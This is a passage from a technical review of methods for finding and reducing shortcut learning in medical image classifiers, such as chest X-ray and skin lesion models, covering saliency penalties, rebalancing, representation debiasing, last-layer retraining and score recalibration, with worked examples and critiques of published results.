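OSCAR compares three models. The first is the model under examination, for example a classifier for effusion. The second predicts the patient's sex from the same kind of X-ray. The third also predicts effusion, but it is trained on data in which effusion is equally common in women and men. For each model, OSCAR divides the saliency maps into regions, ranks the regions within each image and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the examined model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's.

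Some resemblance is innocent, because both models may use the middle of the chest more than the corners. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes what the balanced model can explain. With $r_{ES}$ for the correlation between the examined model and the sex model, and $r_{EB}$ and $r_{SB}$ for their correlations with the balanced model, it is

$$r_{ES \cdot B} = \frac{r_{ES} - r_{EB}\, r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{EB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}$$

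Suppose both models have a correlation of 0.7 with the balanced model. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the partial correlation is only 0.02, so their shared similarity to the balanced model explains almost all of the resemblance. If it is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.61, and some of the resemblance needs another explanation.

On CheXpert, the partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. These high values are less surprising given that the effusion model and the sex model learned from almost the same labels. The training set had 4,975 women with effusion, 4,975 men without it and only 25 patients in each of the other two groups, so the sex and effusion labels matched in 99.5% of the images.

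The team ran a better test by gradually adding misaligned cases, up to 40% of the training set. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose, and the partial correlation fell towards zero. But a linear probe could still predict the patient's sex from the first type of network almost as well as before, with its AUROC falling only from 0.924 to 0.908. OSCAR therefore tracked the change in the model's apparent reliance on sex, while the probe mostly measured how well the network encoded sex.

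To use OSCAR, a developer must name the attribute, have labels for it and train two more models on suitable data. The images must also roughly line up, so that a region shows the same part of the body in every patient. This makes the method better suited to cues that follow anatomy than to a drain or marker whose position varies between images. A shortcut that affects only a small group of patients may not show up in the median.

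OSCAR also depends on the accuracy of its input saliency maps, since combining a thousand maps reduces random noise but not an error they all share. And two models can use the same region for different reasons. A high partial correlation is therefore a reason to change the suspected attribute, or its link with the disease, and measure how the model's predictions change.

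## When an explanation is made part of training

Looking at a saliency map does not change the classifier, and readers often miss what the map shows. Developers can avoid relying on a reader by adding the explanation to the loss, so that training changes the model whenever the explanation highlights a forbidden cue. This is a serious reply to the claim that explanations cannot remove shortcuts, although such an explanation is no longer only post hoc. But the added loss term directly improves only the explanation, and the model's reliance on the cue may or may not decrease as a result.

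### A penalty on forbidden pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have an expert mark the pixels in each training image that should not matter. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = \sum_n \ell_n + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy loss for image $n$, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise, $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also penalizes large parameters. The penalty grows when small changes to forbidden pixels would change the prediction. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

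The small model with a weight of 1 on the disease sign and 2 on the drain shows what such a penalty does. For simplicity, let the penalty be the squared gradient of the score with respect to the drain, which is $w_2^2$. With a penalty weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one penalty step gives

$$w_2 \leftarrow 2 - 0.1 \times (2 \times 2) = 1.6$$

The task loss raises the drain's weight again, because the drain helps to predict the label. For a patient with both the disease sign and a drain, the model's probability is already 0.95, so the task loss adds only about 0.005 to the weight in the same step. As the weight falls, the model becomes less certain and the task loss adds more at each step. If every training patient were like this one and the weight on the disease sign stayed at 1, the penalty and the task loss would balance at a drain weight of about 0.12, so the penalty would remove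 most of the model's reliance on the drain but not all of it.

A stronger penalty would lower the balance point but make training harder to control. With a penalty weight of 10 and the same learning rate, the penalty step would move the drain weight from 2 to −2, and the next one would move it back to 2.

With two classes, the gradient inside the brackets of the actual penalty is $w_2(1 - 2p)$ for the drain, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of disease. This gradient is zero when $p$ is 0.5, so an image on which the model is undecided adds nothing to the penalty, however large the drain weight $w_2$ is.

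Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on digits without squares. A penalty can therefore prevent most of the loss in accuracy when the cue is separate from the evidence and someone has marked it accurately.

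### Penalising a contribution

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can differ from how much a cue contributes to the score. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, therefore penalise an explanation called contextual decomposition. It divides the model's score into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part $\gamma$ for everything else, and carries both parts forward through the layers. In the two-feature model, a patient with the disease sign and a drain has $\beta = 2$ for the drain and $\gamma = 1$. The added loss is proportional to

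$$|\beta - \beta_{\text{target}}|$$

with a target of zero for a cue that should not matter. In practice, the team first converts the scores to a scale like that of probabilities.

The method also uses much less memory during training than a gradient penalty, which requires the computer to differentiate a gradient. Contextual decomposition needs only an additional forward calculation. Developers can also freeze the early layers and apply the penalty while training only the last ones.

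Rieger and colleagues tried this on the skin cancer archive in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They used 21,654 images and averaged the results over three runs:

| Training | AUROC, test images without patches | AUROC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
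| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The improvement from 0.87 to 0.89 is real but small, and leaving out the patch images achieved half of it. The gradient penalty did poorly, but the comparison is not quite fair because the team had too little memory to use larger batches or search more widely for good settings.

These scores are also weak evidence of whether the penalised network ignores the patches. All four networks did better on the full test set, and the one that never saw a patch in training improved about as much as the others, so the lesions photographed with patches were probably easier to recognise even without using the patches. The test set also contains no cancers with a patch beside them, which is the case that matters most. Nauta and colleagues created such cases by pasting patches into malignant images, and doing the same here would be a much better test of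 the penalised network.

Nauta and colleagues also reused the patch outlines from this experiment and noticed that some did not cover the whole patch, so they had to enlarge the outlines before painting over the patches. A penalty based on the original outlines would not apply to the coloured rim outside them, and the network could still use that rim.

### Heat maps that must match the lungs

For chest X-rays, developers can use outlines of the lungs instead of marking each shortcut. In June 2026, Batchuluun and colleagues published a method that trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell real lung outlines from the classifier's heat maps. The classifier receives a penalty whenever the discriminator recognises its heat map as a heat map. Its total loss is

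$$L_C = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is this penalty. The discriminator is needed only during training, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower than before.

The team used a public collection of X-rays in four classes: COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity and normal. They balanced it to 5,000 images per class, trained on half of the 20,000 images, tested on 9,000 of the rest, and then swapped the halves. There was a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.012) in the F1 score, which combines what share of cases a classifier finds with how often its positive results are right.

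This is evidence that the model classifies images from the same collection better, but only weak evidence that it relies less on shortcuts. The collection draws on several hospitals and datasets, so dividing it randomly preserves any link between an image's source and its diagnosis. The team also enlarged the smaller classes with rotated, flipped or blurred copies before dividing the images, so copies of one X-ray may have ended up in both parts. There were only 1,345 original images of viral pneumonia, so most of that class consisted of copies.

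The team measures dependence on the background as the share of the heat map that lies outside the lungs. Training directly pushes the heat map into the lungs, so this measure is almost guaranteed to improve if training works at all. The team acknowledges that a map concentrated in the lungs does not guarantee a correct classification. A model could also rely on the part of a chest drain that crosses the lung without increasing the penalty.

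The same group dropped the discriminator two months later. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, add up the heat map inside the lungs ($A_{\text{in}}$) and outside them ($A_{\text{out}}$) and use the penalty

$$L_{\text{cam}} = \max(0,\; A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}})$$

The map penalty is zero when at least half of the map lies in the lungs, so a classifier whose map is 55% on the lungs and 45% on a hospital's marker is not penalized for the marker. The F1 score of a DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931, but training also included a loss that discourages the network from depending too heavily on texture, shape or brightness alone, so the result does not show how much the map penalty contributed.

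### Learning to outline the disease

Training can also include spatial information without penalising a map. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) compares ways of doing this for vision transformers. These networks divide an image into square patches and combine information from them into a single list of numbers, the class token, which the final layer uses for the diagnosis.

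One network learns to outline the lesion while it learns the diagnosis. Another, BiomedCLIP, starts from an encoder trained to match medical images with text. A third, LVM-Med, starts from an encoder trained to match altered versions of the same image while preserving the relations between images. The team tested the networks on 780 breast ultrasound images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 12,047 chest X-rays with or without a pneumothorax.

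On the pneumothorax X-rays, the patch most similar to the class token fell inside a box drawn around the lesion in 4.0% of cases for a standard vision transformer, and in only 12.1% for the network that also outlined the lesion. An ordinary ResNet-50, which did not outline the lesion, reached 41.0%. Adding the outlining task hardly changed accuracy, which went from 84.7% to 85.6%.

Averaged over the three datasets, the share was 0.168 for the standard transformer, 0.410 for fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, 0.172 for the network trained to outline lesions and 0.138 for fine-tuned LVM-Med. These results do not support the abstract's claim that all three kinds of supervision steer the network towards the lesion. BiomedCLIP and LVM-Med were also trained on other data beforehand, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of supervision.

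The skin images show why an extra task may not change the diagnosis. The network learned to outline skin lesions very well, with an overlap score of 0.934 out of 1. Yet its top patch fell inside the box 26.8% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the standard transformer. A network can encode where the lesion is and still rely on other parts of the image for its diagnosis. But the patch measure shows only which patches resemble the class token. Bai and colleagues did not test their networks on images in which a shortcut had changed or disappeared.

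### Better maps and better models

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the common assumption that if a model generalises well, its saliency maps will highlight the right anatomy. They built two chest X-ray datasets with a strong shortcut and reversed the shortcut in the test images.

One dataset had 5,542 training images, and the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the diseased images came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and in the test images these proportions were reversed. The other had 2,696 training images, and the task was to recognise pneumonia. In training, 90% of the diseased images had one direction of the X-ray beam, and in the test images the proportions were again reversed. The two hospitals were equally common overall, as were the two beam directions, so only their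 link with the disease changed.

The team compared standard training with five methods that use a mask of the relevant region:

- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- ActDiff, which penalises any difference between the network's representation of the full image and its representation of a copy whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled.
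- An adversarial method, which trains the encoder so that a second network cannot tell those two representations apart.
- Training only on the shuffled copies and testing on full images.

For each network they measured the AUROC and how much the brightest part of the saliency map overlapped with the mask, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages over ten runs, using input gradients for the maps:

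| Training | Hospital shortcut: AUROC | Hospital shortcut: overlap | Beam shortcut: AUROC | Beam shortcut: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

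With the beam shortcut, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but an AUROC no better than chance. With the hospital shortcut, training on shuffled copies gave the best AUROC and one of the worst overlaps. Someone choosing between these networks by their maps would often have picked a worse classifier.

GradMask's penalty may have largely stopped the network from using the shortcut, even though it did not get the network to recognise pneumonia. A network that follows the reversed shortcut scores well below 0.5, while one that has dropped the shortcut without learning the disease scores about 0.5.

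With the hospital shortcut, ActDiff improved the overlap by more than half, but the AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. A standard network reached 0.93 when the team removed the correlation between hospital and disease from the data. The remaining gap is far larger than any gain from the mask-based methods. When there was no shortcut to remove, ActDiff reduced the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 for an enlarged heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

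On artificial pictures, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, overlap and AUROC did rise together. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the real shortcuts may not have a clear location. They caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts, so the finding does not rule out a closer relationship elsewhere. The masks were also imperfect standards. The mask for the hospital shortcut was a circle that left out the edges of the X-ray, and for pneumonia even the standard network trained without a shortcut had an overlap of only 0.17.

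### How a cue survives the penalty

A network can satisfy a map penalty and still use the cue. The two-feature model makes this easy to see for gradient penalties. Suppose training replaces the drain's contribution $2x_2$ with

$$4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.75)$$

This is 0 when there is no drain and 2 when there is one, so every patient gets the same score as before. But the function is flat around both values, so the gradient and the penalty are zero for every patient. A penalty on the drain's contribution would still apply, since the contribution is still 2 when there is a drain. Training may or may not find such a solution in practice, but the gradient penalty does not prevent it.

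A cue can also lie inside the permitted region. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray, so preventing a model from using the edges still leaves plenty of evidence about the hospital in the middle. Viviano and colleagues add that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that learns to detect a bright edge inside the mask will also respond to one outside it. This may be why their networks trained on shuffled copies still responded to regions outside the mask at test time.

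Coarse heat maps can also show a cue in the wrong place, because each cell of the last layer combines information from a much larger part of the X-ray than the cell covers. If a cell over the lung carries information about a marker in the corner, the map will show that information in the lung. The heat maps of Batchuluun and colleagues, like Grad-CAM, leave out negative evidence, so the penalty can miss a cue that lowers a score.

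### The cost of knowing the shortcut

Someone has to decide which parts of an image the model must not use, and mark them. In a test on tiny artificial images, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set, to make a network switch from one rule to another. When they included marked images in every batch, 50 were enough. This result is encouraging, but the forbidden pixels were always in the four corners. Rieger and colleagues avoided manual marking because a program could tell the patches from skin by colour. A faint tube in an X-ray is harder to separate from its surroundings.

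The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose, because a model trained with a weak penalty scores better on held-out images that have the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing the penalty until it is about as large as the task loss.

They also propose a method that does not need marks. They train a network, forbid the pixels with the largest gradients, train another network, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later networks began to use the squares again. With this method, nobody needs to know the shortcut in advance, but the expert must still recognise which network uses the right evidence, and the experiments with human readers suggest that maps may not be enough for that.

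A cue is even harder to remove when it has no separate location. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour and reversed the colours in the test images. The colour covers the digit itself, so they could not penalise a region. They penalised the contribution of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. Both methods reached at least 97% on digits with a grey square in the corner, so even the penalty designed for colour recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Blur, noise and brightness in an X-ray also have no separate location, and there is usually no such simple rule for distinguishing them from the disease.

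### Editing a trained model

Explanations can also guide changes to a model that has already been trained. This avoids retraining, but the edit has to change the part of the calculation that the diagnosis depends on.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR, the method that compares a model's maps with those of a model that predicts an attribute such as sex. The extended method compares the maps image by image and groups images with similar patterns. It then uses the results to adjust the model's features while the model processes an image, weakening those in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening those in regions linked to the task. This changes the calculation that produces the output without changing the model's parameters.

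The team tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays from CheXpert and photographs of skin lesions, with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Suppressing the task regions made classification substantially worse, which is causal evidence that the models used information there. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally reduced performance gaps between groups. This is useful in practice, but it does not show that the models relied less on the attribute itself, because strengthening other evidence could also narrow the gaps.

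The method can count a region as evidence of a shortcut because both models give it unusually little attention. For each region, it multiplies two numbers that measure how far the examined model and the attribute model depart from what the balanced model would predict. If both depart by −2, the product is 4, the same as if both had departed by +2. Like OSCAR, the method also works only for an attribute that somebody already suspects.

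Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, look for the shortcut inside the network. An attention head is a component that determines how much information the network takes from each image patch. In their October study, they examined all 144 heads of a vision transformer on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. One head stood out because it concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of the images.

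They then used software to replace the corner with texture that plausibly matched its surroundings. In the 123 images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52, while in the other 77 it hardly changed (0.99). This is good evidence that the corner's contents affect where the head attends. The same head favoured the corner in 158 of 200 images from the NIH collection. But the network was trained only on everyday photographs, so the head cannot have developed as a shortcut for diagnosing lung disease. It probably responds to small areas of high contrast, such as printed text.

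Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether the head mattered for a diagnosis by switching it off in a transformer trained to classify chest X-rays. The prediction changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Switching off three suspicious heads changed the prediction in 9.8% and 11.7% of the two groups, respectively (p = 0.532). With a second classifier, switching off the single head changed one prediction in 200. The edits therefore had no detectable effect specific to the printed text.

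Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information and make up for the missing ones. That is possible, but the classifier may also not use the text for its diagnosis. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because switching off one head changed only ten predictions in the main test. Erasing the text and measuring the change in the diagnosis, rather than in attention, would directly test whether the classifier relies on the text.

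## Changing the data, the representation or the final score

Erasing a cue from an image and scoring the image again shows whether a classifier relies on that cue, but does not reduce the reliance. A developer can try to reduce it by adding a penalty on explanations to the loss, or by changing the training data, the information the encoder keeps, the weights of the final layer, or the score after the network has computed it.

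### Editing the X-rays

Researchers can use edited images to test a model and to retrain it. *RoentMod* uses a program that generates chest X-rays from text. Given a real X-ray and the name of a disease, the program adds the disease to the image and leaves most of the patient's other anatomy unchanged.

These experiments tested whether the models used the presence of one disease as a cue for others, as suspected. The team added one disease at a time to X-rays without abnormal findings and recorded how four existing models' scores for the other diseases changed. Scores based only on each disease's own signs would hardly have changed, but all four models' scores did. Even in Ark+, a large pretrained model whose scores changed less than most, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles.

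Some of these reactions may have been correct, since a model should give a higher score for an enlarged heart when the heart looks enlarged. Two radiology readers checked 800 edited images and found an unintended enlarged heart in 92% of those edited to show fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show the other diseases. The readers judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison, so this figure may be too high.

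The team then trained a new model on real X-rays from NIH-CXR14 and edited copies of them. Each copy shows the same patient, hospital and scanner as its original, so those cues cannot explain why their labels differ. On NIH-CXR14 and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the new model's AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a public model trained only on real NIH images. On outside collections it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six diseases. The two models were trained on different parts of NIH-CXR14, so the edits may not account for the whole difference.

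The new model reacted much less to added diseases, although it had seen edits from the same program in training. It also learned an opposite shortcut. Because each edit added only one disease, the model tended to score a disease too low when another was present. Edits can therefore create a new correlation while breaking an old one. Traces of the editing program could also create one, since every edited image contains an added disease, but the gains on real X-rays from other hospitals suggest that this was not the main effect. The team did not test chest drains.

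### Making rare cases count for more

Rebalancing needs no artificial images. The developer makes all combinations of label and cue equally common in training, either by discarding images from the common combinations or by showing the network the rare ones more often. Weighting the loss has much the same effect. With two labels and two values of the cue, the weight of an image is

$$w(y,c) = \frac{1}{4\,P(y,c)}$$

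where $P(y,c)$ is the share of training images with label $y$ and cue $c$. Suppose that 95% of the cases are aligned and that both labels are equally common. Each aligned combination then makes up 47.5% of the images and each misaligned one 2.5%, so the weights are about 0.53 and 10. A misaligned image counts 19 times as much as an aligned one. In the weighted data, the cue is equally common in sick and healthy patients and no longer predicts the label by itself.

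Müller and Berens tested rebalancing on this kind of skew in February 2026. The task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a woman without effusion or a man with it. They used three test sets: the original, a balanced set in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and an inverted set in which 95% of the cases were women with effusion or men without it.

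Ordinary training (ERM) gave an AUROC of 79% on the original set, 79% on the balanced set and 46% on the inverted set. Rebalancing raised these figures to 88%, 88% and 84%. Both methods used the same network and pool of images, so a lack of usable evidence in the X-rays did not cause ERM's poor score on the inverted set.

With the 19-fold weight, the network trains repeatedly on the same few misaligned images and may memorise them. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that the benefit of reweighting faded during training on several datasets unless they stopped early. They needed validation images labelled for the cue to know when to stop.

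Rebalancing may also help little when the correlation is weaker. In a version of the experiment with handwritten digits, where the cue was stroke thickness, none of the methods Müller and Berens tested improved much on ERM until the correlation exceeded 85%.

### Removing the cue from the representation

Another group of methods tries to stop the encoder from passing the cue on. In adversarial training, two classifiers read the same representation, one to predict the disease and the other to predict the cue. The encoder and the disease classifier are trained to minimise

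$$L_{\text{disease}} - \lambda L_{\text{cue}}$$

where both terms are cross-entropy losses and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second. The cue classifier meanwhile tries to make $L_{\text{cue}}$ as small as possible. In practice, its gradient changes sign on the way back into the encoder, so each step that would make the patient's sex easier to read makes it harder instead. If the method works, even a well-trained cue classifier can do no better than guess.

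A different approach splits the representation in two. Müller and Berens used a representation of only four numbers, with two numbers $z_1$ for effusion and two numbers $z_2$ for sex. They added a penalty for statistical dependence between the two halves:

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2)$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the average loss for predicting effusion from $z_1$ and sex from $z_2$. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation. For a batch of $N$ patients, the computer measures how far apart each pair of patients lies in $z_1$ and does the same in $z_2$. It then adjusts both tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero. With $A$ and $B$ for the adjusted tables,

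$$\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}, \qquad D = \frac{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_2)}{\sqrt{\text{dCov}(z_1,z_1)\,\text{dCov}(z_2,z_2)}}$$

The result is high if patients who are far apart in one half also tend to be far apart in the other. In a whole population, it is zero only if the halves are independent, so it also detects relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

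These are the results for effusion. The last column gives the accuracy with which a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the numbers meant for effusion, where 50% is chance:

| Training | AUROC, original (%) | AUROC, balanced (%) | AUROC, inverted (%) | Sex readable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79 | 79 | 46 | 85 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 84 | 67 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 83 | 64 | 69 |
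| Adversarial and rebalancing | 85 | 85 | 72 | 61 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 79 | 49 | 76 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 85 | 54 |

Distance correlation hardly helped by itself, probably because the penalty conflicts with the task. Suppose a perfect network produces two numbers, one that is 1 for effusion and 0 otherwise, and another that is 1 for men and 0 for women. When the two labels agree in 95% of the images, the distance correlation between these numbers is 0.9, even though each number encodes only its own label. The network can lower the penalty only by getting effusion or sex wrong. After rebalancing, the same perfect network has a distance correlation of zero, so the conflict disappears. Adversarial training has a similar problem, since anyone who knows the diagnosis in the skewed data can guess the patient's sex correctly 95% of the time.

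This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model trained with a penalty on mutual information, another measure of dependence, reached 85% on the inverted set without rebalancing. Training it required an additional network to estimate the dependence and many more steps, so a better estimate may partly overcome the conflict.

For effusion, adding distance correlation to rebalancing reduced the readability of sex from 67% to 54% but raised the inverted score by only one point, well within the variation between runs. Removing the cue may still offer some protection if somebody later trains a new final layer on skewed data.

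Combining rebalancing with distance correlation helped more on retinal scans with an artificial filter as the cue. The task was to find drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The inverted AUROC was 74% with ERM, 90% with rebalancing and 98% with both methods. But all these test sets came from the same collections as the training data, and Yang and colleagues found that corrections made at one hospital do not always work at others.

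### Retraining only the final layer

If the encoder has learned the signs of the disease and the final layer merely gives them too little weight, retraining the whole network is unnecessary. This is the idea behind deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced. The developer trains a network as usual, discards its final layer and fits a new one on a small balanced set of $M$ images:

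$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\psi} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(C_\psi(f_{\theta^*}(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \alpha \lVert\psi\rVert_1$$

The encoder's parameters $\theta^*$ stay fixed. The last term penalises the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, which helps when the balanced set has few examples compared with the number of dimensions in the representation.

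The main example is a set of images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, with 95% of the birds on their usual background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it is lowest. Retraining the model's final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify the bird in those data.

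Another test shows why such a small change can work. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images of birds that always appeared on their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but about 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background usually had more influence on its predictions.

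Izmailov and colleagues compared this method with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest. On the bird images, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ERM. After they retrained the final layer of both networks, the accuracies were 90.0% and 91.1% respectively. Group DRO had apparently improved how the final layer weighted the features rather than the features themselves.

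The medical results are less clear. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to the skin cancer archive in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the combination the archive lacked, and retrained the final layer on 240 images.

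| Test images | Accuracy with ERM (%) | Accuracy after retraining the final layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The network detected many more cancers after retraining, but much of this gain may have little to do with the patches. Pasting in a patch did not make the original network miss more cancers; it detected about 65% of them with or without one. The original training data contained more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining set contained equal numbers. Balancing the classes alone would make a network classify more lesions as malignant, which would also explain why accuracy fell on benign lesions without a patch.

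The 98.6% figure warrants similar caution. In both retraining and testing, every patch beside a malignant lesion was pasted in, while those beside benign lesions were real, so the new final layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the representation. Some responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present, and the new final layer still used some of these mixed neurons. A final layer can change a neuron's weight, but it cannot separate the neuron's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

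Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the final layer often did not improve pneumothorax detection in NIH-CXR14, where chest drains can act as a shortcut. They suggest that the original layer already weighted the features well. But their measure compared patients who had a pneumothorax and no drain against all healthy patients, so it did not isolate the pairs in which only the healthy patient has a drain.

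The network can also discard useful information before the final layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore select features from all the layers and train a new classifier on them. They report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Correcting the score

The simplest intervention corrects the network's output without changing the network. Ordinary training tends to make a classifier's scores reflect how common the disease is among patients with the cue and among patients without it. In the 75/25 drain example, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 75% of the patients with a drain are sick, compared with 25% of those without. This difference raises the score of every patient with a drain relative to those without.

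Prevalence recalibration gives both groups the same starting point. If the scores are accurate probabilities within each group, the corrected score $p'$ follows from

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} + \ln\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

where $p$ is the original score, $\pi_g$ is the prevalence of the disease in the patient's group and $\pi^*$ is the common prevalence. If the scores are not accurate, the developer must also correct them within each group, using images with labels for both the disease and the drain.

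Suppose that a patient with an undrained pneumothorax scores 0.40, a healthy patient with a drain scores 0.75, and the common prevalence is 50%. The sick patient's odds are 2 to 3. Dividing them by the odds for patients without drains, 1 to 3, gives 2 to 1, or a score of 0.67. The healthy patient's odds are 3 to 1. Dividing them by the odds for patients with drains, also 3 to 1, gives even odds, or a score of 0.50. The sick patient now ranks higher, although the network has not changed.

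In September 2026, the team that had imposed the 75/25 split on CheXpert X-rays reported results for real classifiers. A DenseNet trained with ERM had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones. After recalibration, its AUROC was 0.73 on both. Retraining the final layer of the same type of network gave 0.81 on aligned cases and 0.45 on misaligned ones, with large differences between runs.

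The original scores roughly match the 0.99 and 0.12 that the best possible classifier gets in the idealised calculation. The 0.73 is not independent support, because the calculation assumed that value for the evidence in the lung.

Recalibration keeps the order of patients within each group, those with a drain and those without, and changes only how the two groups rank against each other. In a hospital where drains and disease are associated as they were in training, this makes the overall ranking worse, and the corrected scores no longer match the actual risk in each group.

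The correction also overshot with two frozen medical encoders. MedSigLIP went from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned cases and from 0.57 to 0.87 on misaligned cases. MedImageInsight went from 0.90 to 0.73 on aligned cases and from 0.64 to 0.89 on misaligned cases. Both encoders now did better on the misaligned cases, which suggests that a drain now lowered the scores too much, but the gap between aligned and misaligned cases still shrank.

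The CheXpert test sets were small, and the drain labels came from a neural network, so the exact values are uncertain. Recalibration also requires the drain status of every new patient. If the software misses a drain, it multiplies the patient's odds by three instead of dividing them by three, which makes the odds nine times too high. A hospital would need a reliable drain detector or a person to check each X-ray.

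### Post hoc, but not an explanation

Recalibration and saliency maps are both applied after training and leave the network's parameters unchanged, but only recalibration changes the score. Whether a method can reduce reliance on shortcuts therefore depends on whether it changes the calculation that produces the output, not on when it is applied.

After recalibration, the network itself still relies on the drain, so a hospital that switched off the correction would be back to using the old classifier. If somebody erased the drain from an X-ray, the network's own score would fall. The correction would then raise the score because the X-ray no longer showed a drain, and the final output would stay about the same. The system as a whole therefore relies less on the drain, provided that it has accurate information about whether the X-ray shows one.

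### How disease features can survive a shortcut

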